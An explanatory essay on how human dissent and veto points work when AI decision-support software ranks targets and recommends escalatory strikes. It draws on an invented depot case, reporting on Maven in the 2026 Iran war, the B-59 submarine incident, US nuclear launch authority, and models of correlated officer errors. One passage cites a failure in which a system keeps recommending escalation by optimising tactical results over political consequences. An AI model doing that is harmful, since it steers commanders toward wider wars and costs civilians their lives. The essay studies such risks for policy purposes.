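# Independent dissent and human veto points when AI recommends military escalation

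## Who advises, who orders and who can refuse

An order to use military force normally passes through several people. Analysts identify what a sensor has picked up, planners work out how to strike it, lawyers advise on whether the strike would be lawful, a commander decides, and a crew fires. Some of these people can only advise, while others can stop the order by refusing to agree to it. Software now does a growing share of the early work, including recommending targets and weapons, so the people later in the chain often start from a machine's proposal.

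Refusals matter most when the order is escalatory, meaning that it would increase the intensity or scope of force in a conflict or introduce a more serious kind of force, up to nuclear weapons. A first missile strike on the enemy's capital is far more escalatory than another artillery barrage on a trench that both armies have shelled all week, and the enemy may retaliate before anyone knows whether the strike was a mistake.

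### One strike, from sensor to crew

The following case is invented, but its steps loosely resemble an illustration in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on the US military's use of such software.

Two states have shelled each other across a disputed border for two weeks. Neither has struck more than twenty kilometres inside the other's territory. One evening a drone films eleven long vehicles pulling into a depot ninety kilometres beyond the border.

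The footage goes into a decision-support system, software that analyses information, ranks options or recommends actions while a person formally decides. The system matches the footage against satellite images and intercepted radio traffic, labels the vehicles as missile launchers with 87 per cent confidence, and puts the depot at the top of the evening's target list. An intelligence analyst opens the entry, adds a note that the vehicles might be water tankers, and passes the entry on. A planner asks the system for ways to strike the depot and gets three ranked options, each with a weapon, a launch time and an estimate of civilian deaths. A legal adviser reads the package and writes that the strike is lawful if the vehicles are launchers. The commander, a general, has four minutes to decide. She approves the first option, and an aircraft crew receives coordinates and a time.

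| Who | Role in the order | What happens if they object |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Advises | Her section chief can forward the target anyway |
| Planner | Advises | The general can ask another planner |
| Legal adviser | Advises | The general has to read the opinion but may overrule it |
| General | Must consent | The strike does not happen |
| Aircraft crew | Executes | The general can send another crew |

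The analyst's note is dissent, an openly stated objection to a proposed action, whether or not the objector can stop it. This chain has five people and one veto point, a step where a person's refusal is enough to stop an order.

If the standing orders barred any strike deeper than twenty kilometres without the lawyer's written agreement, the lawyer would become another veto point while knowing no more about the vehicles than before. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's version, a military lawyer weighs the risks alongside the commander but has no stated power to stop the strike. The crew is less clearly a veto point. Many armed forces oblige their members to refuse a plainly unlawful order, so the law may support a crew's refusal, but this crew knows only the coordinates, and another crew may be available to carry out the strike. The best-known refusal of the nuclear age, aboard the Soviet submarine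 B-59 in 1962, also depended on whose consent an order needed.

More veto points are not always better, because someone can use one to stop a justified order, which is called a wrongful halt. If the vehicles are launchers and they fire on a barracks the next morning, whoever stopped the strike has caused a wrongful halt.

Officials often answer worries about military AI by saying that there is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person has to act before a system's output leads to the use of force. The invented strike meets that standard because the general had to approve it. It would still do so if she had spent five seconds on the decision, or if the analyst's note had dropped out of the package before it reached her. US policy uses different wording. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a panel discussion from mid-2026, the retired Air Force general Jack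 Shanahan explained that the governing Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which people often confuse with "meaningful human control", the term used in international debate. The directive covers weapons that select their own targets but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, does not cover software that advises the people who select targets.

### What the software puts in front of people

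*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) sorts the ways AI could contribute to decisions to go to war by whose work it takes over. At the lowest level, AI detects enemy vehicles in an image, which junior staff would otherwise do. At the next level, it finds patterns in movements or communications, which is the work of trained analysts. At the top, it does the work of senior analysts, using a broad range of data to produce likely scenarios, perhaps with recommended courses of action. A headquarters usually receives the results as a threat assessment, a target list or a ranked set of courses of action.

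A threat assessment includes a claim about what is there and a very different claim about what it is likely to do. CSET, a research centre on emerging technology at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which accurate models and direct observations are both lacking. At the depot, a second drone could check whether the eleven vehicles are launchers, but no drone could check whether their crews mean to fire at dawn. If a display combines both claims into one confidence figure, anybody who might want to dispute the weaker claim can't see the difference.

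In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's illustration, each entry on a target list includes a confidence level, its sourcing and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that US commanders can use software to generate lists by category, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the software can process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

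A course of action matches a target with a means of striking it. Klare cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who says the system US forces use finds the friendly unit best placed to strike, then proposes a direction of attack and a munition. A commander can pick a target and a strike package by clicking on a screen.

All of this happens before anyone asks for approval. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In the depot case, by the time the lawyer opens the package, the question is which of three weapons to use. The package omits the border zone that both sides have respected for two weeks, because the software has no column for it. It also omits the option of waiting until morning. Somebody can still raise both points, but objecting to a finished package under time pressure is harder than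 giving an opinion while the question is open. One possible failure listed in the memo is that a system keeps recommending escalation because it optimises for tactical results and gives too little weight to political consequences.

Such errors are also hard to learn from. Müller and colleagues observe that when a recommendation is about whether to fight at all, nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise.

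The same tools could also help people object. Shanahan told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that he would like AI to flag sources that contradict a target's label, and to serve as a second and third check before a target goes up for approval. What buyers ask for strongly affects whether the software raises or suppresses objections. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, says in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

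### Maven and the war with Iran

Stanley was describing the Maven Smart System. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts search drone footage. The US company Palantir has since developed it into a platform that, by Shanahan's account, draws on about 170 sources of information. CSET reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. This reduction removes people who might have noticed a problem, though many of the 2,000 presumably had no say over targets. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026.

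The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war was still going on in late November. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by a White House count that Klare cites, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

Commanders have confirmed, mostly in general terms, that AI played a part. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, acknowledged on 5 March that it was using AI tools to manage data, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Six days later its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the tools did in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that he named no system. He said at a Pentagon briefing in April that his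 teams used AI every day, according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Other defence officials have been more specific. According to Terrill, they say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours.

The role of language models, AI that reads and writes ordinary text, is much less clear. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a serving US Air Force officer, describes Anthropic's model Claude as an extra layer of reasoning inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that US forces were using Claude extensively but that it did not draw up lists of targets. That source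 has an obvious interest in saying so, and the contrary reports give no public record that would settle the matter. The Pentagon has meanwhile shut Anthropic out after a dispute over what the military may do with its models. Klare writes that the Pentagon has recruited OpenAI and others to take over, and it is unclear which model Maven now runs on.

More is known about who approves a strike. In his account at the Council on Foreign Relations, Shanahan separates finding a target, where AI may help, from nominating it and deciding to hit it. The decision usually belongs to a three-star component commander, such as the officer in charge of a campaign's air forces. Extremely sensitive targets may go up to a four-star commander, the secretary of defense or the White House. An escalatory strike may well go through more veto points than a routine one, provided someone recognises it as sensitive.

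The time available to vet a target varies widely. Staff vet "deliberate" targets in advance, but "dynamic" targets appear during the fighting, and the whole process for those can take less than ten minutes. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the same panel that a thousand strikes a day leaves about seventy seconds for each, though dividing a day by a thousand gives 86. Both figures assume that one reviewer handles targets one at a time, with no parallel teams or earlier vetting, so they illustrate the time pressure but don't measure how long anyone actually spent on a target.

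Earlier vetting helps only if it is up to date. On the first day of the war, US missiles hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, so the details come from unnamed officials. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that some Central Command staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, and that nobody from the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm reviewed the site. An analyst had recorded changes there in 2019, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. A dissenter in 2026 would have needed that information, although the 2019 entry was not itself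 dissent because nobody was proposing a strike at the time.

Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, and the article notes that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, whereas this site was already on file. Shanahan leaned towards the same view but admitted that he had few facts. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing points to a fault in its software. These accounts are compatible, because software can work as its makers intended while the people around it check less, believing that it is checking for them.

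Very little about nuclear command is public. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the United States is modernising its nuclear command and communications, and that its early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written on AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks (2026) that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from some work on cybersecurity. They also point out that China joined the United States in November 2024 in stating that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. None of this shows whether software ranks options for the people who would advise a president, or which of those people could refuse. Evidence on how objections would fare there has to come from past crises, surveys and simulations.

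### Three questions about the depot

Suppose the eleven vehicles really are water tankers. Whether an objection can halt the order depends on who must consent, how many of them must refuse, and whether the analyst's note reaches anyone with the power to refuse.

The machine's advice can also affect whether people record their objections. An analyst who sees a confidence figure of 87 per cent may decide that her doubts aren't worth writing down. Psychologists study this as automation bias, which means accepting machine advice against the available evidence or missing something because the machine did not flag it. But a warning from the same software might equally prompt someone to write a note that nobody would otherwise have written.

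The value of an analyst's check also depends on whether she and the software make the same mistakes. If tankers at dusk look like launchers to both, her check adds almost nothing, however free she is to object. She will catch much of what the software gets wrong if the two tend to err in different cases.

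## What makes an objection able to stop an order

The analyst who suspects that the vehicles are water tankers could fail to stop the strike even if she is right, because her section chief can forward the target without her. A person holds a veto point over an order if their refusal prevents it from taking effect, whatever everyone else in the chain decides. Influence alone does not meet this definition, because a general who has followed a trusted adviser's objections for years can still ignore the next one.

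The halting rule is the number of objections needed to stop an order. If three officers must all agree to a launch, any one of them can veto it. If any two of the three can authorise it, stopping it takes two refusals. Requiring everyone's agreement stops more mistaken orders, but it also stops more justified ones.

### Advice, delay, disobedience and authentication

Advice doesn't change who makes the decision. In October 1962, after the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, recommended air strikes followed by an invasion. According to a press report on the National Security Archive's website, President Kennedy overruled them. He was the only person in that exchange who could stop the invasion.

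Delaying an order doesn't prevent it from being given later. If the depot analyst asks for another drone pass, she may hold up the strike for twenty minutes, but the general can still order it afterward. Delay amounts to a veto only if the opportunity disappears in the meantime, for instance because the vehicles drive away. It can still be very useful, since another pass may show that the suspected target is a water tank.

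People who refuse to carry out an order do so after someone has decided to give it. The effect of their refusal depends on how many replacements the commander has for them, as with the aircraft crew in the depot case.

An officer who authenticates orders checks that each one came from someone entitled to give it. The officer can stop a forgery but has to pass on a genuine order, even if it looks foolish.

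Even someone with a formal veto may be unable to use it well. The objector has to learn of the order before it takes effect, with enough information and time to form a judgement. The objector also needs the authority to refuse, so that others treat the refusal as final, not as insubordination. Nobody else should be able to bypass the objector or replace them with someone more compliant.

Unlike the other failures, a lack of information makes a veto indiscriminate. A lawyer who could veto the depot strike but knew nothing about the vehicles would be as likely to stop a strike on real launchers as one on tankers.

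### Three officers on a submarine

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Arctic coast for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. On 27 October, American ships and aircraft were hunting one of them, B-59, and dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat. Most compartments were at 45 to 50 degrees Celsius, carbon dioxide was building up, and men were fainting at their posts. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the four submarines' brigade, was also aboard.

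Krulwich's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* (2016) gives the best-known version, in which a captain could fire the torpedo only if all three senior officers aboard consented. Savitsky gave the order and a second officer agreed, but Arkhipov refused. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *A veto on war* likewise says Arkhipov "refused his mandatory approval".

Popular accounts disagree about where the rule came from. The Past's *Cuban missile crisis how one man saved the world from nuclear war* says that B-59 needed three officers' approval, while the other three submarines needed only two. Arms Control Wonk's *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (2010), a blog post by the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon, says that the three officers were supposed to consult Moscow, but had privately promised each other that if they couldn't, they would fire only by unanimous vote. Krepon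 warned that the story was only as reliable as its tellers' memories. The difference matters because Savitsky could have broken a private promise without breaking any Soviet Navy rule.

If either version is right, Arkhipov was in a very strong position to stop the order, because he knew of it before anyone could carry it out, knew roughly what the captain knew, and his consent was necessary. The testimony of the people involved is much less clear-cut than either version.

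Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team aboard, gave his account to the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* presents it in English. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines and said he heard the story from Arkhipov, told it in an interview that the National Security Archive (2022) summarises. Peace News, drawing on the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, retells the memories of Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer. Arkhipov's only known public statement is a talk he gave in Moscow, which appears in *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov, 1997).

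| Witness | Where he was | What Savitsky did | Why nobody fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Aboard B-59 | While submerged, ordered the torpedo made ready | He controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and surfaced |
| Ketov | Aboard another submarine | After surfacing, called for a dive and for the torpedo | A man blocked the stairway, and Arkhipov called Savitsky back |
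| Leonenko | Aboard B-59, but not on the conning tower | Ordered the torpedo readied while submerged, and again after surfacing | Arkhipov saw an American signal and shouted down to stop |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | Was too dazzled by searchlights to give any order | It became clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine |

Orlov and Ketov seem to describe different moments, one under water and one on the surface. Peace News points out that both could have happened, and Leonenko's memories include both. But accounts of the surface episode conflict. In Ketov's version, a signals officer with his equipment was blocking the stairs, so Savitsky could not get below and his order never reached the torpedo officer. In Leonenko's version, the signals officer got stuck behind Savitsky, who had already reached the control room and ordered the torpedo prepared against the US destroyer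 *Cony*.

Accounts even disagree about whether American aircraft fired their guns. Arkhipov spoke of more than 300 shells from aircraft cannon. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, dismisses a similar story because the American Tracker aircraft in it carried no machine guns. The historian Martin Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, readily believed that the aircraft fired because he had served in a US anti-submarine squadron. Peace News adds that a different aircraft, a Neptune, dropped blinding flares for its cameras.

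*U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given the order. But one of them, Ketov, said in 2012 that Savitsky had panicked and called for the torpedo. The National Security Archive says that the commanders tried to suppress the story for almost forty years, and the report they drafted in December 1962 does not mention any incident on B-59. Their early denials are therefore weak evidence that Savitsky never gave the order.

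### Was there a rule, a vote or a veto?

The best support for a formal rule comes from Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the National Security Archive's Russian programmes and interviewed Ketov. According to a press report carried by the Archive, she said two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order before a launch. But the report does not give her evidence, and other descriptions of the rules don't mention three officers.

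Those descriptions also conflict with each other. In Mozgovoi's account, as summarised by Drent, only a special order from the Soviet defence minister could release the nuclear torpedoes, but the National Security Archive (2012) says captains had oral instructions to use them if an American attack holed the hull. In a book by Peter Huchthausen, a retired US Navy captain, an admiral permits nuclear use under attack. Drent finds this less credible because it comes in invented dialogue, and because a captain later in the book opens written orders that match Mozgovoi's account.

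Huchthausen also tells a story, which Burr and Blanton repeat, about another of the submarines, B-130. Its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, wanted to impress the political officer, so he ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one. The officer guarding the nuclear weapon told him that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov later told his men that he had never meant to fire it, because it would have blown them up too.

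The one written rule Arkhipov quoted in his talk covered only conventional weapons. A captain could use them on the orders of the navy's commander-in-chief or if his submarine came under attack. That left Savitsky to decide whether cannon fire alongside the hull was an attack. A three-officer rule could have existed alongside any of these rules, since a navy can require both Moscow's permission and local agreement. The documents that might settle whether it did were still secret in 2022.

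There is less support for a vote, which none of the four witnesses describes. Orlov says that Savitsky consulted two officers before surfacing, which could mean anything from a formal poll to a few hurried words. In Plokhy's reconstruction, three senior officers could not have voted on the conning tower, because only Savitsky, Arkhipov and the signals officer had gone up.

Arkhipov's intervention there looks more like persuasion than a veto. In Savranskaya's retelling of Ketov, Arkhipov called out, "calm down, look they are signalling, not attacking, let's signal back." Savitsky turned, saw that this was true, and told the signals officer to reply. Arkhipov had given him a fact he could check. In Drent's account of the underwater episode, the captain also changed his mind after talking to Arkhipov.

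Arkhipov's position probably helped, though the sources disagree about what it was. Krulwich says he was the flotilla commander and Savitsky's equal, while Peace News says he was Savitsky's superior. The National Security Archive calls him chief of staff, which fits better with Drent's statement that the brigade commander sailed too. Drent also says Arkhipov was "sharing command" of B-59. If Arkhipov could give Savitsky orders, the shout from the tower may have been a command, as Peace News describes it. The same words from a junior officer might have had no effect.

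In Ketov's account, B-59 met few of the conditions for a working veto. Nobody asked for Arkhipov's consent, but he was close enough to call Savitsky back. He had better information because he had stayed on the tower and watched the Americans signal. He had time to use it because a man stuck in a stairway delayed the order, without objecting to it. Ketov, as Sherwin quotes him, credits both "a delay in diving time" and Arkhipov's prudence. Whether Savitsky could have gone ahead without Arkhipov depends on the disputed rule.

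The B-59 incident is therefore poor evidence that requiring three signatures prevents nuclear war. It better supports having a second officer who can see something the captain can't, and a captain who will listen. Sherwin stresses that Arkhipov was aboard only by chance.

The other submarine captains might also not have known that American forces would use small explosive charges to signal submarines to surface. The US State Department had told Moscow this. Drent says Moscow relayed the message and Savitsky received it, but the commanders told interviewers that it never arrived. If Drent is right, Savitsky knew what the signal meant and still took it for an attack after hours of heat and noise, so telling people the right facts in advance may not be enough.

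### How an American president would order a launch

US procedure deliberately does not require the kind of consent that Arkhipov withholds in the popular story. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, states that the president, as commander-in-chief under the Constitution, can alone authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. The president can ask military advisers for their views, but they must then transmit and carry out the order. If warning systems detected an attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the defence secretary and other advisers. The *Defense Primer* (2020) adds that the president does not need the agreement of those advisers or of Congress.

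Senior officers describe their role the same way. Shortly before taking charge of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, General John Hyten said that his job was to give advice and that the authority to order a launch belonged to the president. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). By law, the chairman does not command forces. Someone in that position may hear of an order in time and know enough to object, but still have no power to refuse it.

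Advice can still change what a president does. A history of sole authority on The Republic of Agora (2025) finds that presidents consulted their advisers but did not always follow them, and that plans for total nuclear war horrified presidents, who looked for more limited options. So the person with the final say has often been a restraining influence, as Kennedy was in 1962. But nothing obliges a president to hold a meeting before ordering a first strike, so advisers may not learn of the order in time to argue against it.

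The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or with the means of launching one. It guards against a single officer who goes mad, turns traitor or makes a mistake. Because it applies to the people who handle the weapons, it does not require a second person to agree to the president's order, though many people assume it does.

The two officers who launch land-based missiles check that the order is authentic. Neither has to ask why the president wants to attack or whether the warning behind the order is real. The president first reads out a code to prove his or her identity to a military command centre, which then sends the missile crews a short coded message. In an underground control room, the two officers compare the message with codes from a locked safe, and if these match, they turn their keys together.

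Either officer could still refuse to turn a key, which would stop their own control room from sending its launch command. But each squadron of missiles has five control rooms, and commands from two of them are enough to launch. This redundancy was designed to keep the squadron working if an enemy destroyed some of its control rooms, but it also makes a lone refusal ineffective. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. His job was to check whether an order was genuine, not whether it was wise. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

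### What the duty to refuse unlawful orders adds

US service members must obey lawful orders and must not carry out plainly unlawful ones. These duties apply to nuclear orders because the law of war covers nuclear weapons. A sudden nuclear strike on the population of a country at peace with the United States would be plainly unlawful, and an officer who refused to transmit the order would have a legal defence.

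The law presumes that an order is lawful, and anyone who disobeys risks a court later disagreeing. Military lawyers review the standing attack plans in advance, which strengthens the presumption when a president picks one of them. A missile crew doesn't normally know what its missiles will hit, so it has almost no basis for judging whether an order is legal. The duty to refuse illegal orders is more useful near the top of the chain of command. Hyten said in 2017 that he would tell a president that an order was illegal, and that the two of them would then look for a lawful option. This might change the order a great deal, though the president would still make the final choice.

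Nobody knows what would happen if an officer kept refusing an order. At a Senate hearing in November 2017, Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, said that the military could refuse an illegal nuclear order, but when a senator asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, said at the same hearing that a president could replace a commander or defence secretary who resisted. That would take time and might cause a constitutional crisis, which could be enough to stop the order. But the refusal would work only through delay and political pressure, because the replacement could agree to carry out the order.

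The duty also doesn't cover orders that are lawful but mistaken. If a president sincerely believes missiles are coming and picks a lawful plan in response, the legal case for refusing is weak even if the warning is false. An adviser who doubts the warning has to persuade the president, as Arkhipov persuaded Savitsky.

### The case for few veto points

Defenders of the American arrangement first cite the need for speed. According to Sherwin, an American land-based missile could have reached Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, in 32 minutes in 1962. A missile from a nearby submarine could arrive sooner. Detecting the launch and briefing the president would use up much of that time. If a second official also had to agree but was asleep or on an aeroplane, American missiles might be destroyed before anyone could launch them.

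This is a good argument about launching under attack but a weak one about a nuclear first strike, because the United States would then face no deadline from incoming missiles. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced in 2016 relies on that distinction. It would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Even retaliation could often wait, since submarines at sea should survive an attack on the missile fields.

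The distinction has a serious gap, because someone has to decide whether a launch would be a first strike or a retaliation, and a false alarm makes a first strike look like a retaliation. A veto that applied only to first strikes would therefore not apply during a false alarm, when a sceptic is most needed. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, was such a sceptic. To catch false alarms, a veto must also apply when a country appears to be under attack, which is when the argument from speed is strongest.

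The next premise is that deterrence depends on an enemy believing that retaliation will follow. If a second official can refuse, the enemy might hope for a refusal or try to kill that official first. Counting on a refusal looks like a terrible bet, because the attacker would be staking its survival on an American official declining to retaliate after nuclear weapons had hit American cities. A line of succession would reduce the risk of assassination, as it already does for the presidency.

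Defending allies is a harder problem for anyone who wants more vetoes. The United States has long kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend countries under its protection. Giving an official the power to block a first strike would make that threat less believable. Whether this is a drawback depends on whether the threat should be believable at all. Some people think the threat prevents wars in Europe and Asia, while others think that using nuclear weapons first would be so disastrous that nobody should make it easier. Arguments about launch procedure often depend on this disagreement but can't resolve it.

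The remaining premise is civilian control. Voters choose the president, and a general who could block the president's orders would have power that nobody voted for. The missile crisis partly supports this concern, because on the same day as the B-59 incident, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's authorisation. But a veto only allows someone to prevent firing, so a general could not have used one to launch the invasion that Kennedy refused. A veto still carries some risk, because a general might use it to extract concessions or stop an elected president from defending the country.

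The second person could also be a civilian. In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the legal scholar Matthew Waxman proposed that the defence secretary should certify that a first-strike order is authentic and the attorney general should certify that it is lawful. Both would be weak objectors because the president can dismiss them, and their certificates would not cover whether the strike was wise. The vice-president or the Speaker of the House could object without risking dismissal by the president, but they may know less about the crisis. The Congressional Research Service describes the president's authority as inherent in the Constitution, so any such law might also be challenged in court.

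The case for few veto points is fairly strong for retaliation and much weaker for a first strike in a slow crisis. It is weaker still for conventional escalation, because no country's nuclear deterrent depends on bombing a depot within four minutes. A slow veto could let real launchers escape, but that is an ordinary military risk to weigh against the chance of widening a war by mistake.

### Does approving a recommendation amount to a veto?

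The general in the depot case clearly holds a veto point if the software cannot order the strike without her. Some systems could instead proceed unless a person objects within a set time. Her silence would then count as consent, and the strike would go ahead even if she had stepped away from her desk and never seen the recommendation.

Her refusal also has to last. Klare reported that software can produce a new target list within minutes of an attack. If the general turns down the depot and the system doesn't record her reasons, the same vehicles could appear at the top of the next list and go to a different officer. The strike could then go ahead without anyone overruling her.

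Information is likely to be the hardest condition to meet. Arkhipov could see the American signal himself and tell Savitsky to look, but the general receives the drone footage, the launcher label and the confidence figure through the system whose recommendation she is supposed to judge. In four minutes, she may only be able to confirm that the package is complete and came through the proper channel, much as a missile crew checks a launch code without judging whether to go to war.

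She would be much better able to decide whether to object if the analyst's note about water tankers reached her with the package, or if she could order another drone pass without justifying the delay. Without either, she can refuse the strike but has very little reason to.

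## Why independent objections protect more than shared ones

Suppose the rules for the depot strike change so that the general needs two other officers to agree before she can order it. The vehicles are water tankers, and each of the three officers, judging alone, would approve 30 per cent of mistaken orders like this one. The strike goes ahead only if all three get it wrong. How often that happens depends much more on whether they tend to be wrong about the same orders than on whether the rules add a fourth or fifth officer.

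Officers are independent when one officer's mistake about an order doesn't make another officer's mistake about it more likely. Competent officers will still agree on many orders because they all judge them correctly, and that agreement does no harm.

Error correlation measures how much two officers tend to err on the same orders. If each consents to a mistaken order with probability p, and both consent with probability q, the correlation is (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)). With p = 0.3, two independent officers both consent to 9 per cent of mistaken orders, and the correlation is 0. If they both consent to 19.5 per cent, the correlation is 0.5. It reaches 1 if they always consent to the same mistaken orders.

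### Three officers, one order

If three officers decide independently and each has a 0.3 chance of consenting to a mistaken order, the chance that all three consent is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or about one mistaken order in 37.

To calculate the same chance for officers who share mistakes, we give each mistaken order its own probability x of fooling any given officer. x is near 0 for an obvious blunder and near 1 for a very convincing one. The officers still decide separately, but the same x applies to all three, so their mistakes bunch together on the convincing orders. A common choice for x is a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The number of officers who consent then follows a beta-binomial distribution. The average of x is a / (a + b), and the correlation between any two officers' decisions is 1 / (a + b + 1). Setting a = 0.3 and b = 0.7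 gives an average of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5.

The chance that all three consent is then the product of three numbers:

- One officer consents with probability a / (a + b) = 0.3.
- Given that, another consents with probability (a + 1) / (a + b + 1) = 1.3 / 2 = 0.65.
- Given both, the last consents with probability (a + 2) / (a + b + 2) = 2.3 / 3 ≈ 0.767.

The product is about 0.15, more than five times the figure for independent officers. The probabilities rise because each officer who wrongly consents makes it more likely that this order is one of the convincing ones.

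If it takes two objections to stop the order, the order also passes when exactly one officer objects. For independent officers, this adds 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.189 to the 0.027 chance that all three consent, making the total 0.216. For correlated officers, the chance that two particular officers consent and the other objects is 0.3 × 0.65 × (0.7 / 3) = 0.0455. Any of the three could be the objector, so this adds 0.1365 and brings the total to about 0.286.

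The opposite error is halting a justified order when the vehicles really are launchers. Suppose each officer wrongly objects with probability 0.1, again with a correlation of 0.5, so that the parameters are 0.1 for objecting and 0.9 for consenting. If one objection is enough to halt the order, independent officers wrongly halt it with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Correlated officers all consent with probability 0.9 × (1.9 / 2) × (2.9 / 3) = 0.8265, so they wrongly halt it with probability of about 0.174. If two objections are needed, the probability of a wrongful halt is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028 for independent officers. For correlated officers, it is 0.0495 for exactly two objections plus 0.0385 for three, or 0.088.

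| | One officer alone | Three officers, one objection halts | Three officers, two objections halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken order passes, independent | 0.300 | 0.027 | 0.216 |
| Mistaken order passes, correlation 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.286 |
| Wrongful halt, independent | 0.100 | 0.271 | 0.028 |
| Wrongful halt, correlation 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.174 | 0.088 |

Correlated errors most weaken the rule that lets any one officer veto an order, because that rule depends on one person noticing what the others missed. Two independent officers, each with a veto, would let through 9 per cent of mistaken orders. At a correlation of 0.5, a group would need seven officers to do better than that, and 37 to do better than three independent officers.

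Wrongful halts become rarer under the one-objection rule because mistaken objections also cluster on the same orders. Under the two-objection rule, both errors become more common, and the three correlated officers do barely better than one.

These error rates are invented, and a pairwise correlation doesn't fully determine how often all three officers consent to a mistaken order. If any two officers both consent to 19.5 per cent of mistaken orders, the 0.15 could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.195, depending on how the mistakes overlap. Even 0.09 is more than three times 0.027.

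### Choosing between one objection and two

Changing the halting rule alone cannot reduce both errors. Nuclear forces face the same conflict in an extreme form, since they must always be able to fire on a valid order and never fire otherwise. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan calls this the "always/never dilemma", a term he takes from Peter Feaver.

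Letting one objection halt an order, instead of requiring two, leads to fewer wrongful halts per additional mistake caught when officers' judgments are correlated. Suppose 100 of 1,000 orders are mistaken. With independent officers, the change stops about 19 more mistaken orders and wrongly halts about 219 more justified ones, or nearly 12 wrongful halts for each additional mistake caught. With a correlation of 0.5, it stops about 14 more mistaken orders and wrongly halts about 77 more justified ones, or fewer than six for each.

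A government that thinks a mistaken strike is eight times as bad as a wrongful halt should therefore require two objections if its officers' judgments are independent, but only one if they are correlated. Correlation reduces the wrongful halts caused by a single veto and removes most of the advantage of requiring two objections, although it also makes the single veto much less effective at stopping mistaken strikes.

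The result also depends on how common mistaken orders are. If only 1 order in 100 is mistaken, the break-even points rise to about 127 and 62 wrongful halts for each extra catch. Even that many wrongful halts may be acceptable when an order could start a nuclear war, but probably not for routine strikes on an enemy who is already attacking, where staff would soon look for ways around a rule that stopped a quarter of their justified orders.

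### How officers come to share a mistake

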